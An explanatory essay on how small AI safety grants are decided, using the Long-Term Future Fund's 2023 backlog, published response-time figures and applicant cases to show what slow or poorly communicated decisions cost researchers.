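# Slow grant decisions and what they cost AI safety applicants

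## How small AI safety grants are decided and how long funders take

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Many people in the field work at universities, nonprofits, companies or government institutes. Others work independently and live on grants from philanthropic funds. These grants are often between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of dollars, and each covers some months of work. Many applicants have no salary while they wait for a decision.

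Some applicants have waited a long time for a decision, and since 2023 a number of them have said so in public. They tend to combine three complaints: the decision took months, it came later than the date the funder had given, and the funder did not reply to messages in the meantime. These problems have different remedies. Even a funder that cannot decide faster can give applicants an honest estimate of when it will decide, and write to them if it misses that date.

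### Who applies, and for what

Independent researchers mostly ask for living costs. Manifund, a charity that gives individual experts small budgets to hand out, describes some examples in its fundraising post *Regranting in 2026*. In October 2023 one of those experts gave Rob Long $7,200 so that, instead of applying for jobs, he could spend five weeks studying whether AI systems might be conscious. In July 2023 Joseph Bloom, who had already worked on his own for six months, got $25,000 for another six months of research. Manifund picked these cases because they turned out well, so they are a better guide to the size of a request than to how such grants usually end.

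People changing careers ask for time to retrain. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* gives the examples of a physics PhD who wants six months to work through a machine learning curriculum and a software engineer who wants three months to earn certificates in information security. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, looks for applicants who cannot find enough money elsewhere and may turn down those who can, so it more or less deliberately selects people who could not fully fund their plans without it.

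Founders of new organisations need a first grant. EA Funds, which runs several donor-supported funds, wrote in 2026 that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs at all, and that many institutional funders do not make grants of that size. For example, in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on January 25, 2026, Coefficient Giving typically preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and wanted other funders to take on anything smaller.

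For all of these people, when they get an answer matters nearly as much as what it is. Suppose someone with four months of savings applies for a six-month grant. A refusal after one month leaves her three months to find a job, but an approval after five months may come after she has already taken one. According to EA Funds, applicants who can't get money in time may settle for a PhD or a secure job that does less good. Manifund made a similar point in 2026 about founders deciding whether to leave a job or make a first hire. A long wait is easier to manage when applicants know when it will end, because they can take contract work or ask an employer for a later start date. It is much harder to plan around a wait of several months when they keep expecting an answer the following week.

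### The path of one application

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) used donations to make mostly small grants, largely for AI safety, from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. EA Funds, the effective altruism organisation that ran it, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000. Its fund managers usually evaluated applications part-time, alongside another job.

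In early 2024 the fund's head described what happened to an application after it arrived:

1. EA Funds assigned it to one fund manager.
2. That manager evaluated it, which often meant putting questions to the applicant and checking references.
3. Other fund managers voted.
4. The fund's chair reviewed the evaluation.
5. Outside advisers reviewed the application.
6. The chair gave the applicant a decision, subject to legal review.

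Payment came last, but the process did not always include all these steps. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), a fund manager wrote that a single manager was evaluating the vast majority of grants, after which the chair gave them a sanity check.

An application can stall at any of these points. It can sit unread because its manager has a full-time job elsewhere, or half-evaluated because a referee has not written back. Everything passes through the chair, who "can easily be a bottleneck", wrote Zhang, a fund manager. Waiting for outside advisers to be available can also add time. Lack of money causes delay as well. In 2023 the managers were holding on to some applications that met the old standard but not the new one, hoping that more donations would come in or that another funder would take them.

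Applicants are least likely to foresee the legal review stage. The head gave grants for mental health support as an example of a hard case, because EA Funds had to show that they benefited the public. He also said that most of the long delays had largely separate causes. One application might raise a complicated legal question, while another might be delayed by a bug in the software that tracked applications. If he was right, hiring more evaluators would shorten the ordinary wait but not some of the longest delays.

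Legal review can come after the chair's answer, so a "yes" may still depend on the lawyers' agreement. Other funders also give an initial yes before final approval. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* distinguishes conditional approval by its own staff from formal approval by the outside partner that pays. Coefficient Giving cannot legally guarantee a grant before formal approval, but more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been funded, so applicants there can be fairly relaxed about a conditional yes. It is hard to know how reliable a yes is from a funder that publishes no such figure.

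Funders and applicants mostly use "response time" to mean the time from application to decision, which leaves out the wait for payment. In 2024, the median time from approval to payment at Coefficient Giving was 22 days for individuals and 76 days for universities outside the United States.

### Rolling applications and grant rounds

The LTFF took applications on a rolling basis, so anyone could apply at any time and the managers decided each case separately. The alternative is a grant round, in which the funder sets a closing date, then compares all the applications and decides them together.

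Rolling applications suit people whose need for money doesn't line up with fixed funding rounds, such as a researcher whose training programme ends in August. Funders can decide simple cases in days because those cases don't have to wait for other applications. But nothing forces a manager to decide the difficult ones, so a manager can keep taking easier applications first and repeatedly delay a difficult one without meaning to.

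In a round the hard cases come due on the same day as the easy ones, and the funder can announce that day in advance. The price is a long minimum wait, plus whatever time passes before the next round opens. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for the investor Jaan Tallinn, closed its main 2026 round on April 22, expected to announce recommendations in September, and planned to pay before the end of the year. Someone who applied on the last day could expect to wait between four and a half and five and a half months. Someone who applied a day later went into the next round, which had no date yet. (The fund softens this with speculation grants, which one authorised person can approve alone.)

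### Median, mean and the slow tail

Funders that publish response times usually give an average, and the figure depends heavily on which average they use. Suppose ten people apply to a fund on the same day. The fund decides six applications in 20 days, two in 60 and two in 200.

The median, the middle value when all ten cases are put in order, is 20 days. The total is 120 + 120 + 400 = 640 days, and dividing by ten gives a mean of 64 days. The two 200-day cases, the slow tail of the distribution, account for most of the total but don't affect the median, which would still be 20 days if they had taken two years. A mean far above the median is therefore a sign of a slow tail. Zhang's rough figures for the LTFF in September 2023 show the same pattern, with a median of about one month and a mean of two.

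The mean also depends on when the fund does the count. On day 90 the two slowest applications are still open. If the fund enters them as 90 days, their wait so far, the mean is 42. If it leaves them out because they have no decision yet, the mean falls to 30, less than half the true figure. The median is 20 in every version. A fund that reports on recent applications can therefore look faster than it is, without intending to mislead, because its slowest applications are still open. A fairer count includes only applications old enough for nearly all of them to have closed, and gives the number still open.

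Overdue time, unlike these averages, shows whether the fund decided by the date it told the applicant to expect. It is the number of days a decision comes after that date. If the fund told all ten people to expect an answer within 60 days, eight decisions were on time and two were 140 days overdue. If it had told those two at the outset that their cases would take 200 days, their overdue time would have been zero, though they would have waited just as long.

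### What other funders promise, and what applicants report

Most of the decision times that funders publish are targets. In 2026, Coefficient Giving assessed career grant proposals on a rolling basis and aimed to review them within six weeks, but warned that this would not always be possible. In December 2024, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, its stated target for a wider group of programmes was eight weeks in most cases.

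Larger requests go through more steps, and the advertised response time may cover only one of them. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research promised a reply to a 300-word expression of interest within two weeks, and a decision roughly two months after the full proposal. In the AI governance call that closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving aimed to answer the expression of interest within three weeks and the full proposal within another three, though it expected most replies to come sooner. Successful proposals then went to an investigation, which typically takes one to three months according to Coefficient Giving's general account of its process. If both replies take the full three weeks, the total is about two and a half to four and a half months, not counting the time the applicant spends writing.

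There are few reports from the other side. In the September 2023 discussion that Zhang hosted, one LTFF manager said he had heard the same kinds of complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the grantmaker Longview as about his own fund. This is weak evidence because he was defending his fund against a commenter who had called its delays a severe malfunction, but he was well placed to hear such complaints.

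One applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, itself a small grantmaker, wrote before Open Philanthropy changed its name that it had waited about five months from application to decision. It had asked for up to $1.2 million and received $90,000. It thought the fund was unusually slow that year because it was changing its process, and estimated that decisions in earlier years took two to three months. Five months is still in line with what the fund told applicants in 2026, that evaluation could take three to five months and a whole round six to eight. The fund also cannot recommend money for an independent researcher without a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives the grant on the researcher's behalf, and finding one takes additional time.

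At the quick end, Manifund advertised in November 2026 that it turns grants around "in days instead of weeks". Earlier that year, it said that one of its regrantors, who are experts with their own grant budgets, had decided AI safety grants in under a week, and that the money could go out less than three days later. These are the charity's own claims, from a post that asked for donations, and they describe only approved grants. Manifund also lets anyone post a public proposal with a funding goal and deadline of their choosing. The deadline gives applicants a fixed date, but donors don't have to reply, and applicants whose projects nobody wants to fund may never be told why.

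BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety work, is similarly fast with small sums. In 2026 its *Rapid Grants* offered up to $20,000 with a decision in about five days, and the 1,362 grants made so far average a little over $3,000. Its *Grants* listed a decision time of about four weeks for seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000, as of November 2026. Manifund's *Find funding fast*, from mid-2026, recommends the Rapid Grants for their speed and says that some other AI safety funders still take months.

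Much of the difference in speed between funders seems to come from how many people must agree. A regrantor with a personal budget needs no vote, and Manifund credits its speed to having one person responsible. Grant size also matters, since a funder can afford several mistaken grants of $3,000.

Funders outside this group take longer. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's national research funder, took a median of 195 days to decide on applicant-led grants in 2025–26, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026), and hopes to cut this to 90 days by 2031. Coe and Salmon, in *UKRI’s new strategy*, give the same figure as the time from application to decision, so it can be compared with the response times above.

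There is only an estimate for traditional charitable foundations. In Zhang's 2023 discussion, a commenter with long experience of nonprofit fundraising guessed that they take three to six months on average, and that a funder answering in two months would be faster than about 80% of them. The commenter also had the impression that EA Funds was faster on average than the other effective altruist funders under discussion. The commenter wondered whether traditional foundations were the right comparison, with good reason, since foundations deal mostly with established organisations, and a university scientist who waits 195 days for a research council usually draws a salary throughout.

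## The Long-Term Future Fund's backlog of 2023

In 2020 the LTFF had about five fund managers, held three grant rounds a year and received 211 applications. In the year to March 2023 it received 878. Asya Bergal chaired the fund during most of that growth. In August 2023, when she had decided to step down, she wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023) that the fund had not stayed fast and reliable as it grew, and that she should take a fair share of the blame.

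### More applications for part-time managers

Applications had been rising well before 2023. The fund received an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, according to a report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

Bergal estimated that the part-time managers who evaluated applications worked 3 to 10 hours a week, possibly less by 2023. The fund asked for at least five hours, but she said people did less in practice. In the September 2023 discussion that Zhang hosted, Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, put the total at around one and a half full-time staff. That is about 260 hours a month, or slightly under three hours for each of 90 applications, including any time spent questioning applicants, checking references and voting.

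Rolling applications made the work harder to organise. Bergal had pushed for them after she became chair in February 2021, and she still thought they had increased the fund's impact by bringing in good projects that other funders would have missed. But under the old system, managers could plan around three busy periods a year. Now each application had its own deadline, and dozens of new ones arrived every month. Keeping up required steady weekly hours from people who had no line manager at the fund. Bergal wrote that it was difficult to count on anyone for this, "chiefly and including me".

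More and more of the work also went through the fund's chair. The chair had once been a fund manager who also assigned applications. By 2023 she also tracked deadlines and gave a second opinion on every application that only one manager had read, which by then was most of them. Managers kept leaving to focus on their main jobs, and their replacements needed more of her help. She estimated that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its evaluator had been at the fund.

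Hiring a weaker manager could slow down the step that was already slowest, because when Bergal, the fund's chair, doubted a new manager's summary of an application, she felt she had to read the whole application herself. Her hours were limited because she also worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Zhang attributed some of the fund's past problems to Bergal's uncertainty about whether the LTFF was a better use of her time than that job.

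### FTX's collapse and the 2023 shortfall

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become a major funder of AI safety work, collapsed in November 2022. More people then applied to the LTFF, and the field as a whole had less money. Daniel Eth, another manager, thought a higher funding bar also led to more deliberation per grant, because the borderline cases were now better projects. The collapse also took up managers' time. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, wrote that she had left because of her post-collapse duties on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that legally housed EA Funds.

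The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund made earlier that year. The fund still spent about $1 million a month from March through May 2023. On July 3 it had $992,870 in reserve, about one month's spending, and it hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. It was also trying to become more independent of Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of its money in 2022. To ease the change, Open Philanthropy agreed to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million over six months.

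Meanwhile, the managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the applications that were good enough to fund, to wait for donations. Bergal expected to make several of these grants after the fundraising. Unlike a rejection, a hold kept that possibility open, but it left applicants without an answer while the money was uncertain.

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the LTFF's bar also rose several more times because the fund was short of cash, and that it peaked around September 2023. An application that was good enough in May could therefore have fallen below the bar by September, even if the project hadn't changed. Donors eventually used up the whole Open Philanthropy match, and by spring 2024 the bar was back to around its early 2023 level.

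At first the fund did not tell the people affected. A reader of the report by Bergal and colleagues asked whether the fund had notified anyone, having just spoken to an applicant who did not know about the hold and now suspected that it explained the wait. Someone from the fund replied that they planned to do so that week unless donations suddenly increased. The fund understandably did not want to announce a delay that new money might end within days, but an applicant deciding whether to take other work needs to know about the risk while the outcome is still uncertain.

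Another applicant then wrote that they had applied at the end of April and had received neither a notice nor a rejection. They had emailed twice over four months and got no reply. The fund apologised for the long delay and for missing the emails, and said it had just sent an explanation. With the eight-week limit that EA Funds gave on its website, this applicant should have had an answer by late June, so the decision was already about two months overdue. The fund may have had no money for the project, but it could still have answered the emails. (AI Safety Support, a small nonprofit, ran out of money while it waited for the fund.)

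### The dispute of September 2023

By September, the fund was short of money and managers' time. When Nuño Sempere asked in Zhang's discussion how long applicants were waiting, Zhang called the delays, which averaged about two months, "obviously very bad" and said he hoped to do somewhat better. He also admitted that, because money was so short, he was putting fundraising and public communication ahead of answering applicants quickly.

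Ryan Carey, a commenter, thought "somewhat better" was too modest. He pointed out that a two-month mean presumably included many easy decisions, so the hard ones must have taken much longer. EA Funds was still promising an answer within eight weeks, and typically within four. It warned applicants that it might not meet their deadlines, but didn't mention that it might take longer than eight weeks. Carey had also heard that applicants sometimes had to send several emails, weeks after the promised date, to find out what was happening. He wrote that if the fund could not manage the basics, donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should perhaps look elsewhere.

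Zhang called the criticism very fair, but Caleb Parikh, who headed EA Funds while Bergal was still the LTFF's chair, disagreed. He accepted that the fund was slower than its website indicated, but doubted that Open Philanthropy was generally faster and said he had heard similar complaints about other funders. He added that between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund's mostly part-time managers had evaluated more than 1,000 applications and recommended about $13 million across more than 300 grants.

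Zhang later explained that he and Parikh meant different things by "basic". Parikh was comparing the fund with similar funders, while Zhang was judging from the inside by how far things had gone wrong. He had often felt that his own work was not under control. Carey's standard was that funders should publish accurate decision times and, when they missed a date, give applicants a new one, at least on request.

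Parikh's comparison with other funders is a reasonable defence against the charge of slowness, though he had little data. It does not excuse the eight-week promise, because a fund can meet its own deadlines even if its peers are slow. Nobody at the fund defended that promise. Bergal called it "real bad", Zhang had thought it was already gone, and Parikh agreed that the fund should set more accurate expectations. He added that doing so would not have increased the fund's impact by more than 10%, and that Zhang agreed. That may be right, but correcting a sentence on a website takes almost no effort, so even a much smaller gain would have justified it.

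EA Funds corrected the text that autumn. It now said it aimed to answer most people within three weeks and everyone within two months, but warned that the funds could not currently manage this. The three-week aim was still shorter than the LTFF's most recent published median of 29 days.

### Did the workload grow fivefold?

Habryka thought it unfair to say that the fund lacked the basics when its "grant volume" had grown about fivefold over the previous one to two years, especially in the last eight months. Without that growth, he wrote, the fund would probably have been doing very well. Carey accepted that a temporary fivefold increase could cause serious trouble.

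The published counts don't support the figure over that period. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023, or about 2.6 times, but most of that increase had happened by 2022. The early 2023 rate was only about 30% above the 2022 average. Applications then fell to 75 a month, based on the 825 that Zhang and colleagues counted in the 11 months from May 2023.

Applications did grow fivefold from 2020, when the fund received about 18 a month, but that was roughly three years before Habryka wrote. If "grant volume" meant grants made, the growth since 2020 was even larger, from 34 to 263 a year. But the number of grants paid out later fell, from about 20 a month between January 2022 and April 2023 to about 13 a month over the following 11 months.

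The fund's evaluation work probably grew faster than the number of applications, because a smaller share of them were easy to reject. The acceptance rates that Bergal and colleagues published imply that managers turned down about a quarter of applications without a full evaluation. In the next reporting period the share was 153 of 825, or 19%. By March 2024 Parikh estimated that fewer than 10% of recent applications were obvious rejections. Nothing published shows how much faster the work grew.

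A commenter named Rebecca (apparently not Rebecca Kagan) objected to Carey's use of the word "temporary". She wrote that it suggested a couple of months, and that after eight months to two years a fund should have adapted, for example by automating its deadline reminders. Zhang replied that the fund already had automatic reminders. He suspected that the problem was partly habit, because a manager who misses one deadline will more easily miss later ones. If he was right, extra staff alone would not have fixed the missed deadlines. Zhang thought the fund should probably clear the backlog and then make particular people responsible for other people's deadlines.

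### How long applicants waited

EA Funds published several sets of response times up to March 2024. They cover different funds and periods, so they can't show whether decisions got faster.

| Applications covered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | 29 days | not given |
| LTFF, all time, as of August 2023 | not given | 54 days |
| All EA Funds, last 30 days, as of March 2024 | 15 days | 14 days |
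| All EA Funds, last 60 days, as of March 2024 | 20 days | 23 days |
| All EA Funds, last 90 days, as of March 2024 | 20 days | 25 days |
| EAIF, all decisions, June 2023 to March 2024 | 27 days | 42 days |
| EAIF, paid grants only, same period | 57 days | 61 days |

Bergal gave the 29-day median alongside the 54-day mean and warned that the mean was very unstable. If both had described the same applications, the faster half would have waited at most 29 days on average, so the slower half would have averaged at least 79 (2 × 54 − 29). This is only a rough guide, because the all-time mean includes the years of grant rounds. Esben Kran, a commenter, asked under Bergal's post and again in Zhang's discussion for the full distribution, the change over time and separate figures for accepted applications. He got no answer in either place.

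Quick rejections also lower the median, so it understates how long serious applicants typically waited. If the 29-day figure includes the quarter of applications that managers rejected without a full evaluation, and all of those applicants heard within 29 days, then only a third of the remaining applicants would have had an answer by day 29.

The figures for March 2024 look much better. They cover all EA Funds combined, and Parikh compiled them quickly in reply to complaints, including one about a five-month wait at the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), the LTFF's sister fund. One critic objected that recent applications could not yet have had long waits. The critic proposed counting only applications at least three months old, and reporting the share still unanswered and the 20th, 50th, 80th and 95th percentiles of waiting time. Parikh thought this was reasonable.

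The objection is strongest for the 30-day figures. If applications arrive steadily, those from the last 30 days are 15 days old on average. Parikh said that this group included applications that were still open. If he counted them at their age so far, the mean and median would both be about 15 days even if the managers had decided none of them. The published figures were 14 and 15 days, so they are almost no evidence of how quickly the managers made decisions.

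The longer windows are more informative. If the fund had made no decisions, the 90-day mean would have been about 45 days, but it was 25. On the same assumptions, the 60-day and 90-day means together imply a mean of about 29 days for people who had applied two to three months earlier, and that number would rise if any of them were still waiting. When Parikh counted only closed or only open applications, the results mostly changed by 0 to 10 days, which is a lot when the mean is 25.

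The size of the LTFF's queue gives a separate check on its wait times. When a queue is steady, the average wait in months equals the number of applications in it divided by the number that arrive each month. Parikh said the LTFF had more than 100 applications in its pipeline. Dividing 100 by 75 new applications a month gives 1.33 months, or about 40 days. If quick rejections spend almost no time in the queue, we should divide by the 61 a month that received a full evaluation, which gives those applicants an average wait of about 50 days. Both estimates could be too high for new applicants if managers were still clearing old cases, or if the pipeline included approved grants awaiting payment. Still, 40 to 50 days seems a better guess for the LTFF in early 2024 than 25.

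Parikh also reported that applicants who filled in an anonymous feedback form rated the processing time 4.58 out of 5 and communication with evaluators 4.7. He did not know what proportion of applicants had filled it in, and those who never got a reply may be less likely to respond. He acknowledged that the averages did not fully reflect applicants' experiences, since most of the bad ones came from missed emails and miscommunication, which were hard to count.

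The EAIF's figures suggest that successful applicants wait longer than the median for all decisions implies. *March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) gives a median of 27 days for all the fund's decisions and 57 days for the grants it had paid. Of its 266 applications, the fund approved 49 and rejected 93 without a full evaluation, so quick refusals pull down the overall median. Part of the gap may be time spent on payment, because the report uses "response time" for all decisions and "turnaround time" for paid grants without defining either. The 57-day median also leaves out approved grants that were still unpaid, including $168,000 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities that was awaiting due diligence.

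## What waiting cost applicants

### AI Safety Support

AI Safety Support was a small nonprofit that helped people enter the field, especially those who didn't already know anyone in it. It ran a newsletter and a Slack workspace, offered free health coaching, and fiscally sponsored other people's projects. Its founder, JJ Hepburn, had received grants from both the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2023 he was waiting for another decision from the LTFF when the organisation's money ran out, and he announced an indefinite pause.

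A few days later Hepburn learned that he had not heard back because the fund was short of money and had put some applications on hold. He concluded that his project must have met the fund's normal standard, or the managers would already have rejected it.

A few weeks before that, Hepburn had been talking to someone who could personally have paid for a year of AI Safety Support. By Hepburn's account, the donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF was still undecided. The donor assumed the fund had plenty of money, and so took the delay to mean that the managers had concerns about the project. If Hepburn had known the real reason for the delay, he could have told the donor, who might then have helped him, the fund, or both.

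The donor's inference was reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor thinks a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a well-funded grantmaker still has 10% of good projects and 30% of bad ones undecided after four months. Out of 100 good and 100 bad projects, 10 good and 30 bad ones are still waiting, so the chance that a waiting project is good falls from 50% to 25%. If the grantmaker is short of money and has half of the good projects waiting, but handles bad ones as before, then 50 good and 30 bad projects are waiting, and the chance is about 63%. To interpret the delay, the donor needed to know whether the fund was short of money, and one sentence from the LTFF would have let Hepburn tell them.

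It is less clear that this would have saved AI Safety Support. Hepburn said lack of money was only part of the reason it closed, though one commenter believed it was the whole reason. He was also burnt out. He had lost sleep over the decision and worried about when he could follow up again without seeming pushy to the person who would decide whether he kept his job. Eventually he realised that even if the grant came through, he would not want to be running the organisation when it next needed funding. When someone asked whether he had tried Manifund, he replied that funding wouldn't help at this point.

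Still, the waiting contributed to these other reasons. Hepburn said a core part of his decision to stop was not wanting to be an applicant again. An earlier answer, or the donor's money, would probably have kept the organisation going for another year, perhaps long enough to find someone else to run it.

### Igor Ivanov's application

Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist, applied to the EAIF for a small grant to offer free therapy to people in effective altruism who could not afford it. He is not an AI safety researcher, but his case is relevant because the EAIF shared its management and application form with the LTFF, and because he published a detailed timeline.

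| Date | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 20, 2023 | 0 | Ivanov applied, with a hard deadline of November 24. An automatic reply said to expect a decision before then. |
| November 24 | 35 | The deadline passed without an answer. |
| December 5 | 46 | Caleb Parikh, acting chair of the EAIF, apologised and said an update would come within a few days. |
| December 18 | 59 | Parikh apologised again and expected a decision that week. |
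| January 30, 2024 | 102 | Parikh wrote that the fund was interested in a grant on different terms, subject to legal review. |
| February 23 | 126 | Parikh was still consulting lawyers and said he would send an update within two weeks. |
| March 8 | 140 | Ivanov still had no final decision and went public. |

A therapist can't suddenly drop existing clients, so Ivanov had stopped taking new ones before November to make time for the project. He read the January email as a yes, so he turned away all new clients and made promises to other people. He said he lost money, his reputation suffered and the stress affected his mental health. Over the whole period he sent 35 emails to three fund managers, or one every four days. In several of them, he asked what he should do after the January message, and he said Parikh replied only when another manager asked him to.

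Both managers who had handled the application apologised. Tom Barnes, who evaluated it first, said he should have started sooner and replied more fully in February. He reached an initial view only on November 20, four days before Ivanov's deadline. He also said that the EAIF had five part-time managers in the summer of 2023, then three after Open Philanthropy distanced itself from the fund, and by late 2023 only Barnes, part-time, and Parikh. He doubted that the fund had had the equivalent of more than about a quarter of one full-time employee over the previous three months.

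The shortage of evaluators explains only part of the delay. Barnes finished his recommendation on November 30, day 41, but Ivanov did not hear about the different terms until two months later. When he went public, he had waited 140 days, 99 of them after the evaluation was finished.

Parikh attributed the later months of waiting mainly to legal issues. He believed the fund could not show a clear public benefit from the original proposal, so it had rejected that version in January and begun exploring another. He said he should have given a more realistic time frame for a grant of this kind. Legal issues affected other applications too. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), Parikh wrote that many of the legally unusual grants he was most excited about, including some to individuals, had taken disproportionate time.

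Parikh and Ivanov disagreed about whether the fund had broken promises. Parikh said he had generally given dates as aims rather than commitments, and accepted the blame for not making this clear. Ivanov then quoted the December 5 email: "we will provide you with an update within the next few days". That is a commitment, but the fund's statement on December 18 that it expected to decide that week is a prediction. The last date is harder to judge. Ivanov said no update came within the two weeks, but Parikh said he had written on March 4 that the fund was exploring the grant and that it was legally difficult. Ivanov may not have counted this as an update because it told him little new.

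Some commenters thought Ivanov was partly responsible for his loss. One pointed out that an expression of interest is not a commitment, and that a professor who resigned because another department had expressed interest would be taking a huge risk. Another said Ivanov should have explained his constraints, since few grantmakers would know how hard it is for a therapist to drop clients. Parikh said he had not realised that Ivanov had completely stopped taking new clients.

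Ivanov said his application had made clear that he meant to start soon after the deadline. Someone else defended him, arguing that pausing new clients was his only ethical option if he wanted to be ready to start without abandoning anyone. But he could also have started later. Academic projects often begin six months or more after the award, and the commenter who gave the professor example suggested that applicants propose starting a set number of months after the funder confirms the grant.

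The objection is much stronger for January than for October. In October, Ivanov was preparing for a decision that the fund had told him to expect within five weeks. In January, he knew that lawyers still had to review the grant, and he should not have made promises to other people. (Outsiders cannot check how encouraging that email was, because Parikh asked him not to post screenshots for now.) But he then asked the fund what to do. A one-line reply telling him to keep taking clients until the lawyers had finished would have prevented much of the later damage.

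### Savings, safer jobs and people who don't reapply

A delay can be expensive even when nothing else goes wrong. Suppose a researcher lives on $4,000 a month and applies for $24,000 to work for six months. If she has no other income and waits four months for a decision instead of one, she has to cover another $12,000 in living expenses, half the value of the grant.

If she began with $16,000 in savings, she would have $12,000 left after one month and nothing after four, and the grant would still not have been paid. The grant would cover her next six months but would not rebuild her savings, so she would have none when she next applied. If she were refused after four months, she would have neither savings nor a grant. If she knew the wait would be that long, she could halve the extra cost by earning $2,000 a month from contract work during the three additional months.

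Many newcomers to the field face this risk. Bene reports that 63% of all past scholars at MATS, a research training programme for AI safety, applied for funding as independent researchers immediately after the programme.

EA Funds pointed out that some applicants take a safer job instead, but nobody seems to have counted how many do so because a decision was late. Not every such case is a loss to the field, since the fund would have turned some of these applicants down anyway and some of the jobs are useful.

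A slow application may also put people off applying again. After Hepburn announced that AI Safety Support was closing, several people told him about their experiences with the LTFF. Some had been funded more than once but found the process so unpleasant that they didn't reapply, and they left their projects or the field entirely. Hepburn said such people often don't look for money elsewhere either, perhaps because they assume other funders are similar. He also knew potential donors who didn't want to give to the LTFF because they had heard more bad stories about it than good. He had still encouraged people to apply.

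A fund would not see most of this in its own records. Parikh said applicants very rarely withdrew from EA Funds, and he was fairly sure slowness explained at most 5% of the withdrawals. But withdrawals don't include people who never reapply. Hepburn gave up on his project while his application was still open, so in the fund's records he would have looked like any other applicant waiting for an answer.

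### Who can afford to wait

The usual advice is to save first. The careers charity 80,000 Hours defines personal runway as the number of months someone could easily live if they stopped working (*Why even our readers should save enough to live for 6-24 months*, 2015). A person with $10,000 who spends $1,000 a month has ten months of runway, or twenty if they could quickly move in with their parents and cut their spending to $500. 80,000 Hours recommends at least 6 to 12 months for most of the people it advises, and up to 24 for more flexibility.

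People still give similar advice in AI safety. *Stop applying and get to work*, a post from late 2025, urges people who keep getting rejected to start useful projects without waiting for approval, if they have a sufficient financial safety net. One reply suggested having enough money to last at least six months longer than you expect to need, and preferably a year longer.

This is sensible for people who can follow it, but the researcher in the example above would need to save $24,000 to $48,000 before applying. Other replies pointed out that many people can't do this, including those with dependants, large student loans or families who can't support them. One commenter had seen people feel pressured to quit their jobs or degrees to prove their commitment, when doing so would have put their whole family in financial trouble. Mid-career people may have savings but also more to lose. In *Grantees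 how do you structure your finances and career*, someone who wanted a life stable enough to raise a family asked whether grants were viable at all, and suspected that a $50,000 grant would be worth much less than a $50,000 salary with health insurance and a pension.

The 80,000 Hours example also shows why family support matters. With the same savings and the same project, one applicant can have twenty months of runway and another ten, because only the first can move back in with family. When decisions are slow, a fund partly selects for people with that kind of support, even if it never asks about it.

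Another suggestion, made in response to Ivanov's complaint, is to assume that waiting for each grant will use up to six months of runway and add that amount to the request. The commenter thought that asking for 30% or even 40% more might not reduce the chance of approval by much. But six months of living costs would double the request for a six-month project, and would add 40% only if the project lasted 15 months. The extra money also doesn't help anyone whose application fails.

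Saving separately is an inefficient way to insure against a risk. 80,000 Hours gives the example of people who each have a one in four chance of needing $20,000 after losing their job. Each must save the full $20,000 alone, but if four of them pooled their savings, $5,000 each would be enough on average. Slow grant decisions create the same problem, because every applicant has to save for a six-month wait even if only a few will have one. If a fund could tell those few early on, the others could save much less.

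### How common the harm is

We can't tell from the public complaints how often any of this happens, because people with a grievance are more likely to write about a fund than people who got a prompt answer. An LTFF applicant responded to Ivanov's post saying they had waited four months with emails unanswered, and several EAIF applicants had similar stories. Another person had recently had good experiences with the EAIF. One grantee found the process stressful but thought that a few months was not unreasonable in itself. For that grantee, the main problem was that the form had suggested a much faster answer.

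Applicants also have a reason not to complain publicly, because they may need the same funders again. One person who criticised the EAIF under their own name had worried that it would hurt their future in effective altruism. Another commented anonymously and kept the details vague so that the managers could not identify the case. Hepburn knew of at least one person who had drafted a post about the LTFF but did not feel comfortable publishing it. A similar worry appears in hiring. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*, which draws on interviews with experienced professionals entering the field, reports that one of them held back from giving feedback to organisations that also served as references. Nobody knows whether the cases that go unreported outweigh the exaggeration caused by self-selection.

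On EA Funds' feedback form, applicants rated processing time 4.58 out of 5 on average and the overall process 4.67, which suggests a much happier group. But the response rate is unknown, and a high average can hide a badly treated minority. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, the average would still be about 4.58 if roughly one respondent in ten gave the lowest mark and everyone else gave the highest. The survey is decent evidence that most respondents were satisfied, but it provides little evidence about the slow cases.

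Academic science has better data on what happens when research money arrives late. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of American biomedical research through renewable multi-year grants called R01s. Sometimes a laboratory's renewal comes through only after the old grant has run out. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked university payment records to tax and earnings data to follow about 4,200 people who worked in some 600 laboratories with a single R01. Its difference-in-differences design compared the change in outcomes for people whose laboratory had a funding gap of more than 30 days with the change for people whose laboratory had no such gap. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups, as long as both would otherwise have followed the same trend.

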